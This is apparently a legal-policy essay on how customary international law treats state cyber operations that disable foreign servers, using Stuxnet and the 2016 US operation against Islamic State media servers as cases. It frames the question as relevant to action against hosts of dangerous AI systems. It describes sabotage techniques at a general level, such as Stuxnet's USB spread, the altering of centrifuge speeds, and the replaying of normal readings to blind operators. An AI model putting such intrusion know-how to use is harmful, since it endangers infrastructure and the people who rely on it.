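# Disrupting Foreign Servers: What States Have Done, What They Said, and What It Means for Action Against AI Hosts

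## How acts, statements and silence create international custom

A disruptive operation is an action by one state that disables, degrades or deletes computer systems or data in another country, rather than only copying information. States have carried out such operations for well over a decade, using malicious code, police seizures and missiles against targets ranging from uranium centrifuges to commercial data centres. The acting state is the one that carries out the operation, and the host state is the one where the targeted machines are located. The host state is not necessarily the opponent, since a militant group's server may well be in a friendly country.

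The law on these operations matters for artificial intelligence because a dangerous AI system would also run on a server, on a cluster or in a data centre (an "AI host"). A government that wanted to disable an AI host abroad would face much the same legal question as one that wants to wipe a militant group's files from a foreign server.

No treaty deals specifically with that question. *The Sound of Silence* (Sander, 2019), a study of how governments talk about law in connection with cyber operations, described states as resistant to new treaties for cyberspace and reluctant to say in public which unwritten rules apply there. The United Nations Charter restricts the use of force, but a server can be disabled in many ways that few people would call force. For those, the answer depends mostly on customary international law, which consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally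 follow a practice and accept it as law. To find such a rule, a lawyer has to look at what states did and what they said about it. States have usually said little about disruptive operations, so it matters a good deal how much their silence counts as evidence.

### Practice and acceptance as law

The standard guide to identifying custom is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The UN General Assembly set up the Commission, an expert body, in 1947 to codify and develop international law. The 16 conclusions are not a treaty, and their weight depends partly on how states receive them. Their core test, that a rule of custom exists where there is "a general practice that is accepted as law", is uncontroversial.

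That formula has two elements. State practice is what states do, say officially, or knowingly refrain from doing. *Opinio juris* is the belief, shown by a state's words or conduct, that the law requires or permits the practice. Neither element is enough alone. States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but none of them thinks the law requires it, so the Commission treats this as mere usage. A legal belief that no state acts on is, in the Commission's phrase, "mere aspiration". A lawyer must look for separate evidence of each element and cannot infer the belief from repeated practice alone.

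Governments with a strong interest in freedom of action accept this. In its 2018 comments to the United Nations on the draft, the United States objected at length to giving international organisations a part in making custom. But it said it was "axiomatic" that custom results from general and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation.

The International Law Commission sets no number or minimum period for the practice needed to create custom, although it rules out "instant custom". The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, and it has to include the states that the alleged rule particularly concerns. For a rule about disabling foreign servers, those would presumably be the countries that host many servers and the few that have the means to attack them, though the Commission warns against equating "specially affected" with powerful. Practice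 by a handful of states might be enough if other states' failure to respond amounted to acceptance. The instances also have to be comparable. The Commission cites a 1927 ruling, the *Lotus* case, for the point that only close analogies can reveal a general principle, which makes it hard to count a missile strike and a remote deletion as two examples of one practice. Only acts by states count as practice. If a software company takes down a criminal network by itself, that does not directly contribute to custom, though a government's reaction to it might.

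The clearest evidence of *opinio juris*, according to the Commission, is an express public statement on a state's behalf that custom permits, forbids or requires a practice. Published opinions of government lawyers are also evidence, unless the government ignored the advice. Considered statements by senior officials usually count for more than casual remarks or statements by junior staff. Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in March 2020 that lawyers in the field "pay close attention to States' explanations of their own practice". *National position of the United States of America (2020)*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre associated with NATO, reproduces his remark.

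### Why secret acts make poor law

An operation that no other state knows about cannot help create custom. Custom grows out of what states do and how others respond, and no government can accept or reject conduct it has never heard of. The International Law Commission therefore requires that practice "must be known to other States (whether or not it is publicly available)", and finds it hard to see how confidential conduct could contribute before then. A protest that one foreign ministry sends privately to another can count even if it is never published.

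The fullest debate about how custom forms concerns espionage. Many scholars argue that because nearly all states spy nearly all the time, custom has created exceptions that make spying lawful even where it would otherwise break a rule. Navarrete and Buchan (2019) reject this view in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*. They argue that most spying is secret and so does not count as practice, and that states have in any case avoided defending it in legal terms. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* makes the same argument and quotes the opposing view fairly. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of cyber law, thinks it implausible to call copying data a violation of sovereignty, because the practice is so common and legal condemnation of it so muted.

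Part of the secrecy argument is weaker for disruption than for spying. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn of the copy, whereas somebody notices when a wiped server stops working. But the damage alone doesn't show that a state caused it, or which one, and many operations remain somewhere between suspected and known for years. Even when a leak or a technical investigation exposes an operation, other governments learn of the act but still have no evidence that the acting state believed it had a right to do it.

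### When silence counts

Under the third paragraph of the Commission's conclusion 10, a "failure to react over time to a practice" may be evidence of acceptance as law, provided that states "were in a position to react" and "the circumstances called for ...".

A state is in a position to react only if it knows of the practice and has had enough time and the ability to act. The International Law Commission presumes that a state knew of an event if it was so widely reported that the state must have known. The Commission's main example of circumstances that call for a reaction is a practice that affects the silent state's own interests or rights, usually for the worse. Both conditions are meant to exclude silence that has nothing to do with law, and a state may always offer another explanation for its silence. Failure to protest carries particular weight when another state took concrete action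 that the silent state knew about and that caused it immediate harm.

Applied to a disruptive operation, this test gives different results for different governments.

The test concerns reactions to what other states do, so it does not cover the acting state's own silence. A government that says nothing about its own operation has expressed no legal belief, and nobody may supply one on its behalf. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, said it had no authority "to ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". A refusal to confirm or deny an operation does not express a legal belief either, and the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog treats such a refusal, in the case of espionage, as a sign that *opinio juris* is missing.

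The host state's silence comes closest to meeting the Commission's conditions, because the operation happened on its soil and probably did some harm there. Even so, inferring from this silence that the host accepted the operation as lawful is wrong more often than it might seem. The host may not know who was responsible. It may have agreed in private, in which case its silence reflects consent to one operation and is not evidence of a general right. Sander lists further reasons why victims of cyber attacks keep quiet: thin evidence, a wish to conceal what they detected or how exposed they are, fear of escalation, and the lack of any effective reply, since publicity followed by inaction may invite more attacks. Most of these reasons are unrelated to legality, and the Commission's conditions are meant to exclude silence that has such causes.

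One of Sander's explanations for states' silence is harder to classify. States that are both able to carry out cyber operations and vulnerable to them face what he calls, after the scholar Kubo Mačák, a "glass house dilemma". They want strict rules to protect their own networks and loose rules for their own operations, so they keep their legal position vague. This silence is related to law, but a state can want a permissive rule without accepting that one exists.

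Acquiescence is different from acceptance of a general rule. It is consent inferred from a state's silence when the state knew of a claim and could have been expected to object. In 2008, in a dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over the island of Pedra Branca, the International Court of Justice held that silence can have this effect only where the other state's conduct "calls for a response". The International Law Commission cites the case but notes that it arose in a different context. A host state that does not object to an intrusion may weaken its complaint about that intrusion, but it has not conceded that all states may do the same to each other.

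The silence of states that are not directly affected is the hardest to interpret. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog observes that one would expect a victim state to protest, but that a bystander has a clear reason to speak only when the conduct breaches a duty owed to the whole international community, such as the bans on genocide, torture and aggression. According to the blog, it is unsettled whether less serious conduct calls for a reaction from bystanders. The Commission accepts that certain practices may affect all or virtually all states, which leaves some room to give their silence legal weight. An attack on a data centre with customers in forty countries would be more likely to qualify than the deletion of one group's files. In most cases, though, the silence of uninvolved states is weak evidence of their legal views.

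### Breach and claim of right

The *Nicaragua* judgment contains the standard explanation of why rules survive even though states often break them. In the early 1980s the United States trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It was also responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports and for attacks on ports and oil installations. A reservation to the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they had to decide what custom provided. This was difficult because the principle of non-intervention was supposed to be custom, yet the judges themselves acknowledged that violations of it were "not infrequent".

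The International Court of Justice held that a customary rule does not need perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and treat contrary conduct as a breach rather than as the sign of a new rule. When a state acts in a way that looks incompatible with the rule but defends itself by an exception the rule already contains, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence is a bad one. Similarly, a motorist who swears that he was under the speed limit accepts that there is a limit. If he instead says that the limit no longer applies on that road, and other drivers agree, the rule may weaken.

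The Court then applied this reasoning to whether states had acquired a general right to support opposition movements abroad, as several had recently done. American officials had justified various interventions by citing the target country's domestic policies, ideology, armaments or foreign policy. The Court treated these as statements of policy, not assertions of law. The only legal justification the United States relied on was collective self-defence, the right to use force on behalf of another state that has suffered an armed attack. Nicaragua had voiced sympathy with rebels in El Salvador but had not claimed a legal right to help them. The Court therefore found that no such general right existed. It added that a state's open claim to a new right could help change custom, but only if other states shared the claim in principle.

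The Court also treated American silence as evidence against the United States. When it considered whether states have a right to respond with force, on another state's behalf, to interventions that fall short of an armed attack, it took the absence of any American claim to such a right as an indication of *opinio juris*. Article 51 of the Charter requires a state using force in self-defence to report to the Security Council, and the United States had never sent such a report about Nicaragua. The Court held that custom contains no duty to report, but that a missing report may help to show whether the state really believed it was defending itself. The omission carried more weight because the United States had itself argued in the Security Council that a failure to report contradicts a claim of self-defence.

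A government that sabotages a foreign network weakens the rule less if it denies the operation than if it announces that the law allowed it. The International Law Commission adopts the Court's approach and adds that breaches are particularly unlikely to undermine a rule when the state concerned denies the violation or voices support for the rule.

This reasoning has two limits. First, states' conduct must still generally match the rule, so denials could not indefinitely sustain a prohibition that almost every state secretly ignored. Second, the reasoning assumes that states already recognise a rule that the conduct would breach. Where they disagree about whether a prohibition exists, an unexplained operation could be a breach that the acting state is hiding or an act that it considers lawful, and the operation alone does not show which.

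### What an acting state could claim

Two prohibitions matter most. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and customary law forbid states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The International Court of Justice distinguishes the gravest uses of force, which it calls armed attacks, from lesser ones by their scale and effects. The principle of non-intervention forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. States disagree about whether sovereignty also forbids lesser intrusions into computers.

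An acting state that wanted to justify itself could name one of five legal bases.

- Consent: the host state's government agreed to the operation. The Court accepted that a government may invite intervention but held that an opposition group may not.
- Self-defence: the state answered an armed attack with force that was necessary and proportionate. The *Nicaragua* judges expressed no view on attacks that are only imminent.
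- Countermeasures: the act would normally be unlawful, but it answers an earlier breach by the state at which it is aimed and tries to end that breach. It must be proportionate, and in *Nicaragua* the Court allowed it to the injured state and refused it to a third state that stepped in to help.
- Necessity: the act was unlawful but was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. This plea is narrow, but it does not depend on any earlier wrong by the host state.
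- No rule broken: the act was never unlawful, so it needs no excuse. The International Law Commission notes that where there is no prohibition, a state need not point to a right.

A state's choice among these arguments has consequences beyond the single case. A state that pleads consent, self-defence, countermeasures or necessity leaves the underlying prohibition intact, because it claims only an exception or an excuse. It would strain the law only by stretching the exception, for instance by calling something an armed attack that nobody had called one before. A state that says no rule applied is disputing what the prohibition itself covers, and if enough other states agree, or stay silent when they ought to object, the prohibition may come to cover less.

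### A scale of official response

States that carry out such operations seldom name any of these. The scale below sorts what they do instead, so that the cases that follow can be compared. No court or treaty uses it, and it measures only what a government says, not whether the operation was lawful or even happened.

| Step | Official response | What the acting state does | Value as evidence of custom |
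|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denial | Says that it did not carry out the operation | No legal belief in favour of the act; an existing prohibition stays intact |
| 2 | Silence | Says nothing | No legal belief; the act counts as practice only if other states know of it |
| 3 | "Neither confirm nor deny" | Refuses, on the record, to say either way | As for silence |
| 4 | Official hint | An official publicly suggests that the operation took place, without confirming it or giving details | Helps to make the act known; still no legal belief |
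| 5 | Acknowledgement without a legal claim | Admits the operation and gives military, political or no reasons | Clear practice; no legal belief |
| 6 | Acknowledgement with a legal claim | Admits the operation and names the rule of international law on which it rests | Clear practice and a legal belief that other states can accept or reject |

The step from five to six matters most for custom, and it is easy to overstate. A government that says only that it "complied with international law" stays on step five, because it has given other states no particular rule to agree or disagree with. An operation can move up the scale years later, when a government starts to boast about what it once kept secret. A government can also be on two steps at once, for example when a general drops hints while the foreign ministry declines to comment. In such cases, the Commission advises looking at the state's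 practice as a whole and, if it remains inconsistent, possibly giving it less weight.

Sander made a comparable attempt to sort silences in 2019, but he examined how victim states respond to destructive cyber operations in peacetime. He found at least four kinds of silence. A victim may not say whether an incident was an attack or an accident, as when Iran did not at first realise that sabotage was making its centrifuges fail. It may take no public position on who was responsible or on any response, as Saudi Arabia and Qatar did with Shamoon, a program that erased hard drives in both countries from 2012 onwards. It may name the culprit without making a clear legal claim. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, President Obama blamed North Korea and spoke of "cyber vandalism", a phrase with no clear legal meaning. Finally, it may allege a violation of international law without identifying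 the rule, as Britain did in October 2018 over a series of Russian operations.

The two schemes overlap in part. Sander's category of silence about whether an attack took place has no counterpart on the acting state's scale, because an acting state knows what it did. Naming a culprit without mentioning law resembles step five on that scale, as does Britain's unspecified accusation, because neither identifies a rule. Denial and the official hint appear only on the acting state's scale, because a victim has no act of its own to deny or hint at. Navarrete and Buchan's work on espionage is closer to the scale. It sorts accused states' answers into denials, refusals to confirm or deny, pleas of mistake and non-legal justifications. A plea of mistake would fall on step five here, as would an appeal to national security that cites no rule.

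Sander's categories remain useful for the host state's side of each case. If the acting state defends an operation on legal grounds and the host state contests it on legal grounds, other governments can choose between two positions. If the acting state refuses to comment and the host calls the damage a technical fault, other governments have almost nothing to respond to.

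## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear sites

Stuxnet, the best-known disruptive operation, ranks near the bottom of that scale because no government has ever acknowledged it. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, called it the first known malicious software designed to do material damage through the control system of critical infrastructure.

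### How the worm reached the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at supersonic speed, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers govern the motors. The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm inside. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, worked out a probable route from the code, though they called the scenario speculation:

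1. The attackers obtained plans of the control system and tested their code on a replica.
2. A contractor or insider, perhaps unknowingly, brought in an infected USB drive.
3. The worm spread through the local network using flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet patched. Certificates stolen from two companies made its files look legitimate.
4. Removable drives took it across the last gap, to the Windows machines on which engineers program the controllers.
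5. Where it found the right Siemens software and equipment, it rewrote the controllers' instructions and hid the changes from anyone who inspected them.

The new instructions changed the speed of the motors in a repeating cycle. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) described it in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The code drove the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then restored the normal speed. The cycle began again after another 27 days. The changes in speed were probably meant to wreck the centrifuges by making them vibrate.

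The operators saw nothing wrong during an attack because the code switched off the alarms and sent the control room signals of normal operation, which it had spent weeks recording. An older version used the same method while closing valves on the gas supply. It was apparently active by late 2007 and affected six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). One of the planners later said that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. As long as Iran mistook the sabotage for breakdowns, it would not protest.

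### How much damage it did

The usual estimate of Iran's losses to Stuxnet is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred this figure because Iran removed about that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010, which was more than normal breakage would explain. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. Participants in the sabotage programme also put the loss at nearly 1,000, but dated it to the summer of 2010, after the worm was discovered.

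Estimates of the share of centrifuges lost depend on whether one counts all those installed or only those running. The Christian Science Monitor put the loss at more than a tenth of capacity, based on the 8,692 centrifuges Iran had installed by November 2009. The Cato Institute put it at about 980 centrifuges, or a fifth of the total, which fits the roughly 5,000 that were running. It also noted that Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms during the attacks, and that later assessments put the delay to the nuclear programme at a matter of months. The Institute for Science and International Security found in a further report, quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium.

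The uncertainty matters because much of the legal argument about Stuxnet depends on whether it physically broke anything. CCDCOE's legal analysis *Stuxnet* did not accept the replacement of centrifuges as proof that the worm had broken them, because that centrifuge model was old and often failed anyway.

### What the governments said

On 1 June 2012 the New York Times, citing participants, reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together. D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprinted much of the story as a teaching case for the Red Cross. The programme, code-named Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush in 2006. President Obama expanded it and let the attacks continue even after a programming error had released the worm onto the internet. The story gave a strategic reason for the programme, which was that Bush saw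 few other good options, but did not describe how either administration had dealt with international law.

The Hill reported in *Iran seeks to file suit against cyberattackers* that American officials declined to comment, which is at most step three on the six-step scale. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said that "somebody crossed the Rubicon", but he had left office and named nobody, so his remark does not count even as an official hint. Anonymous participants gave an account that made the operation widely known, but they did not speak for a state either.

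Neither the United States nor Israel had an easy legal justification. Roscini argued that the attacks could not be justified as countermeasures, because Iran's alleged breaches of its nuclear obligations did not legally "injure" either state and because countermeasures may not involve force. He also rejected self-defence, since making a nuclear weapon is not itself an armed attack. Lawfare argued that the attacks could have been lawful self-defence, but only if reliable intelligence had shown that Iran was at least on the verge of having a weapon. The weakness of these arguments may have encouraged both states to stay silent, though the wish to keep the programme secret would explain their silence equally well.

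In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted around the same time that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Iran did not confirm that the software was Stuxnet or that the affected plant was Natanz.

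### What Iran alleged in law

For almost two years after that, Iran made little of the incident. Colonel Gary Brown, an American military lawyer whom Carpenter and Grufman quote, wrote in 2011 of Iran's "non-position" and its missed opportunity to complain about an unjustified attack. Iran apparently protested to the United Nations at the time about the killing of its scientists, but not about Stuxnet. A letter it sent there in 2021 cites earlier letters about the killings by document number, the first from 2010, but none about Stuxnet.

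In September 2012 Salehi, by then foreign minister, told the United Nations that all states had a legal obligation not to attack or sabotage peaceful nuclear facilities. He asked the Security Council to act against states that carried out cyber attacks on them. According to Ynetnews, he was speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing countries, and did not name the United States or Israel. In Roscini's reading, Salehi called Stuxnet a "grave violation" of international law and the UN Charter, but Ynetnews reports that he applied the phrase to any attack on a peaceful nuclear site.

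The most explicit statement came in February 2013 from two officials at Iran's UN mission, Alireza Miryousefi and Hossein Gharibi, in The Christian Science Monitor's *View from Iran*. They named Stuxnet, called the cyber attacks on Iran illegal and quoted Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force. They also wrote that existing prohibitions were too weak and that the world needed a new treaty, which makes their claim of illegality somewhat less clear. A newspaper article by a press officer and a counsellor also carries less weight than a minister's speech. Iran had now alleged illegality, but it had made no formal statement calling Stuxnet a use of force or an armed attack, or claiming a right to respond in self-defence.

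### The power failure of April 2021

Iran reacted much faster to the next major sabotage at Natanz. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power supply and damaged centrifuges underground. The nuclear analyst David Albright told Zero Day that a sudden blackout can wreck centrifuges because they have to slow down gradually. Some early reports, including one in The Jerusalem Post, called the incident a cyberattack, but the saboteurs probably used explosives, so it is an imperfect match for Stuxnet, which had the same target.

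Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif wrote to the UN Secretary-General the next day, in a letter that USIP (2021) reproduced in full. He called the sabotage "nuclear terrorism" and "a grave war crime", and asked for the letter to go to both the General Assembly and the Security Council. He withheld final judgment on the culprit but strongly suggested it was Israel, and he now described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. Iran's ambassador in Vienna sent a separate letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which circulated it. By August, Iran's mission to the UN was blaming Israel outright in *Iran's letter to UNSC President on threats of the Israeli regime* (2021).

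The White House said the United States was "not involved in any manner". Israeli media, citing unnamed intelligence sources, credited the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

Zarif's letter is angry but legally cautious. He reserved Iran's right to take "all necessary measures" to protect itself but cited neither Article 2(4) nor self-defence under Article 51. His use of "war crime" is odd because a war crime requires an armed conflict, and he did not say that one existed. The letter to Vienna went further, stating, though only in general terms, that any "armed attack" on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the Charter's principles. Iran's practical response was to announce 1,000 more centrifuges and enrichment to 60 per cent, the highest level it had ever acknowledged.

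### Experts and states

Academic lawyers have been much less hesitant. The *Tallinn Manual* is a study of the law of cyber warfare that an international group of experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Michael Schmitt, its lead author, told The Washington Times (2013) that the group unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. The experts' minimum test was whether a cyber operation harmed people or damaged objects, and Stuxnet broke centrifuges. They split on whether the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force. Roscini reached much the same view, provided that somebody proved the damage. Iran's vagueness about its losses therefore weakened its best legal argument.

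No government has adopted the experts' conclusion. Corn and Jensen, writing about the sabotage of Chinese AI data in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* in 2024, observed that many people call Stuxnet a use of force but no state has. The 2013 newspaper article comes close to an exception. Still, the experts' unanimity is evidence of how existing rules might apply, not of what states accept.

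Iran's general position has since moved closer to theirs. In August 2020 its armed forces declared that cyber operations affecting vital national infrastructure can violate the ban on the use of force, and that the gravest of them would permit self-defence, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Iran (2020)*. But ten months later, Iran's ambassador, Takht Ravanchi, told the Security Council that his country was a victim of Stuxnet and did not classify the attack. His *Statement on Maintaining international peace and security in cyberspace* (2021) also dismissed accusations of cyber attacks made without agreed standards of proof as "merely politically motivated". Iran would find that principle awkward if it wanted to press a case about Stuxnet.

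### Two readings of Iran's restraint

One explanation for why Iran said so little is that it did not think anyone had broken a grave rule. The legal scholar David Fidler argued in 2011 that states' silence after Stuxnet, including Iran's, suggested they did not think it triggered the rules on force, armed attack and aggression. He suspected that the big cyber powers wanted high thresholds so that they could conduct such operations. The other explanation is that Iran did object but had reasons to say little. It may have wanted to hide how far the intruders had got, avoid admitting an embarrassing failure, and escape pressure to hit back. A commentary carried by Good Morning America argued that a government that can avoid acknowledging an attack faces no domestic demand for retaliation.

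Under the International Law Commission's test, a state's silence can count as evidence only if the state was "in a position to react". Iran was not in that position until 2010, because it knew only that its centrifuges kept breaking. Its silence in those years is therefore not evidence for either explanation.

Fidler's reading is strongest for the period from late 2010 to mid-2012. By then Iran knew that an attack had harmed it on its own soil, and it was already writing to the UN about other covert attacks. Doubt about the culprit explains some of the delay in protesting. In a paper for ISODARCO, an arms-control school, the Iranian diplomat Ali Asghar Soltanieh wrote that anonymity makes legal action very difficult. But doubt does not explain all of the delay, since in 2021 Iran protested within a day without waiting to settle who was responsible. The larger problem for Fidler, which Roscini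 identified, is that no state had acknowledged Stuxnet or offered a legal justification for it, so Iran had no claim to acquiesce in.

Iran spoke publicly about Stuxnet from September 2012, but did not call it a use of force. Zarif also avoided that term after the 2021 blackout, though few lawyers would doubt that blowing up another country's power supply is a use of force. Its absence from Iran's speeches about Stuxnet is therefore poor evidence that Iran thought sabotage by code was different from sabotage by explosives.

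The pattern of Iran's protests also favours the second explanation. Iran complained promptly about murdered scientists and a blackout, which the public could see, and slowly about a worm whose effects it could conceal. Pride could also explain the delay, since Ahmadinejad admitted problems with only a "limited number" of centrifuges. Fear of escalation is a weaker explanation, because Iran openly promised revenge in 2021. However, Iran may have protested quickly that year partly as a bargaining tactic, since it was in talks about reviving the 2015 nuclear deal and Zarif used his letter to demand an end to sanctions. None of this proves that Iran privately regarded Stuxnet as a use of force in 2010, but its restraint cannot safely count as acceptance that the operation was lawful.

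The silence of other governments is even weaker evidence, although some had grievances of their own. Falliere and colleagues traced infections to more than 155 countries, and about 40 per cent of the infected machines were outside Iran. Roscini suggested several possible reasons for the silence: some of Iran's neighbours were pleased by the delay to its programme, the facts were uncertain, the Arab uprisings were absorbing attention, and some states wanted to run similar operations themselves. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2012 statement is also evidence against assuming that other governments were content. But it concerned only peaceful nuclear facilities, so it would be of little help to a country protesting about an attack on an ordinary data centre.

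## The 2016 US operation against Islamic State media servers

In November 2016, the United States launched Operation Glowing Symphony against Islamic State. US military hackers broke into the accounts the group used to publish propaganda, deleted its files and locked its staff out. Stuxnet had hit machines belonging to the state it targeted, whereas this operation targeted a militant group whose servers were hosted in several countries, some of them American allies. SecurityWeek's *US Military Claimed 'Success' in Hacking ISIS* called it the first offensive hacking operation the Pentagon had acknowledged.

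### The orders

U.S. Cyber Command, the part of the American military that conducts cyber operations, planned and ran the campaign. The news site Motherboard and the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, later obtained redacted papers about the campaign through freedom-of-information requests. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) arranges them by date. The main ones are below.

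| Date | Document | What the released text shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2016 | Task order and first amendment | Creation of Joint Task Force Ares, to damage and destroy Islamic State networks, computers and phones |
| 12 September 2016 | Concept of operations | Goals and measures of success, mostly redacted |
| 4 November 2016 | Notification plan | Almost nothing |
| 7 November 2016 | Mission checklist | A schedule for notifications and updates |
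| 8 November 2016 | Authorization | Permission to carry out the operation, with no start date |
| 10 December 2016 | Message to the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Notice that the operation exists, and little else |
| 1 July 2017 | Extension | Proof that the operation was still running |

The May orders required the task force to coordinate with other forces and with intelligence agencies, but put no limit on where in the world it could pursue the group's networks. The task force also reported to Cyber Command, not to Central Command, which was running the war in Iraq and Syria. Martelle took this as a sign that it could operate globally. A September briefing by U.S. Cyber Command, *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY Overview*, contains the phrase "within Iraq and Syria", but redactions around it make it impossible to tell whether the phrase covers the whole plan or only part.

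The missing start date matters because the State Department's top lawyer gave a speech on the law of cyber operations on 10 November. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* dates the command's assessment of the first 30 days to 15 December, so the operation must have begun by 15 November. Vumetric's *Documents Describe US Cyber Command's Campaign to Hack ISIS* (2020), a news digest, puts the launch on 10 November itself, possibly because one of the task force's briefings carries that date.

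### Taking over the accounts

The operation began when a young Marine reservist noticed that Islamic State was distributing its videos and magazines worldwide through only ten core accounts and servers, which its administrators also used for purchases and file sharing. WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), based on interviews with operators and commanders, reported that the task force got into the network partly through phishing, or tricking someone into clicking on a harmful link or file. The task force then planted malware, searched for stored passwords and tried to take over administrators' accounts, because an intruder who appears to be an administrator can reach almost any part of a network.

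On the first night, teams at Fort Meade logged in as Islamic State members. They took screenshots for intelligence, deleted folders and changed passwords to lock the owners out. After taking control of the ten central accounts, they worked through a list of further targets for five or six hours. In a second phase, the task force caused slow downloads, failed uploads and dropped connections, and tried to make them look like ordinary faults. A host government would have had as much trouble as Islamic State recognising this phase as an attack.

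The ten accounts and servers were outside Iraq and Syria, on machines around the world that also held other customers' data. The task force therefore spent months running small missions to show that it could remove Islamic State material from a server without disturbing something vital on the same machine, such as hospital records. U.S. Cyber Command formally estimated that the operation would have no collateral effects, according to its *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. That estimate concerned damage to other users. Even if the deletion caused none, a host state might still have had a right to object to the intrusion.

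### Did it work?

Both of Cyber Command's assessments concluded that the operation had "successfully contested" Islamic State in what the command called the information domain, by taking up the group's time and resources. But the 30-day assessment described some of the effects as temporary and admitted that the full impact was hard to measure.

Intelligence officers, however, concluded about a month into the campaign that its effect was short-lived at best, because the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers. Nakashima reported this in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (2017), the Washington Post story that first revealed the operation. A former defence official told her that Cyber Command counted a temporary disruption as success, while the analysts wanted proof of a lasting effect. But participants told WNYC that most of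 the group's media servers were still down after six months. Ashton Carter, the Defense Secretary who had pressed for the campaign, wrote in 2017 that he was "largely disappointed" with Cyber Command's effectiveness against the group.

Martelle offered some outside evidence from Twitter, where Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, had tracked English-language extremist activity from February 2016 to April 2017. Activity declined overall during that period, but it rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, when it dropped sharply and did not recover. The timing fits the operation well, and one of Cyber Command's objectives was to disrupt the group's use of social media.

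But the correlation is weak evidence that the operation caused the drop. The data cover one language on one platform, whose owners could also remove accounts, and the decline had started nine months earlier. Islamic State was also losing territory and staff. Cyber Command timed its work to coincide with the ground offensive in Mosul, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate. Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint told Nakashima that the group's propaganda output had dipped from mid-October to January, so the dip began weeks before the operation. Kohlmann thought the deaths of so many of the group's propagandists would have reduced its output anyway.

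The after-action papers criticize coordination more directly. Before striking a target, Cyber Command had to check that it would not ruin another agency's work, for example by deleting a server that spies were watching. It found this process, known as deconfliction, "too immature to execute" and the vetting of targets "lengthy and difficult", according to documents quoted in the CyberScoop article *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains in its mission against ISIS* (Vavra, 2020). It could not store the terabytes of data it captured. Its communication with other agencies was adequate during planning but declined once the operation started.

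One redacted passage refers to an adversary that "exploited" some opportunity during the operation. Vavra took this to be Islamic State. But Martelle told the Washington Post's newsletter that other parties had been interested in activity on the group's networks, and Marks, in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS*, named Russia and Iran as examples. If the adversary was another state, a hostile government may have known more about the operation than some of the governments on whose territory it took place.

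### The dispute over telling allies

The Pentagon drew up a list of about 35 countries, besides Iraq and Syria, where hosting companies might hold Islamic State material. It planned to start deleting the material at the end of September 2016 without telling those countries' governments. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI objected when they found out, and the dispute led to a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room.

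According to Nakashima, CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper argued that the United States had to give notice, especially to allies. They feared that secret operations inside friendly countries would damage cooperation on policing, intelligence and counterterrorism. Carter, Cyber Command's Admiral Michael Rogers and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the military's existing authority did not require notice and that the operation would not harm anyone else's data. They also warned that news of the operation might leak, which would tip off Islamic State and show other adversaries what Cyber Command could do.

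Both sides had a point. Files are easy to move, so a leak from any one of 35 governments could have spoiled the operation everywhere. But the Pentagon was asking allies to accept something the United States would probably not have tolerated itself. A former official asked Nakashima to imagine the American reaction if an ally interfered with servers in the United States without warning. This is the glass house dilemma that Sander described, and it divided the US government.

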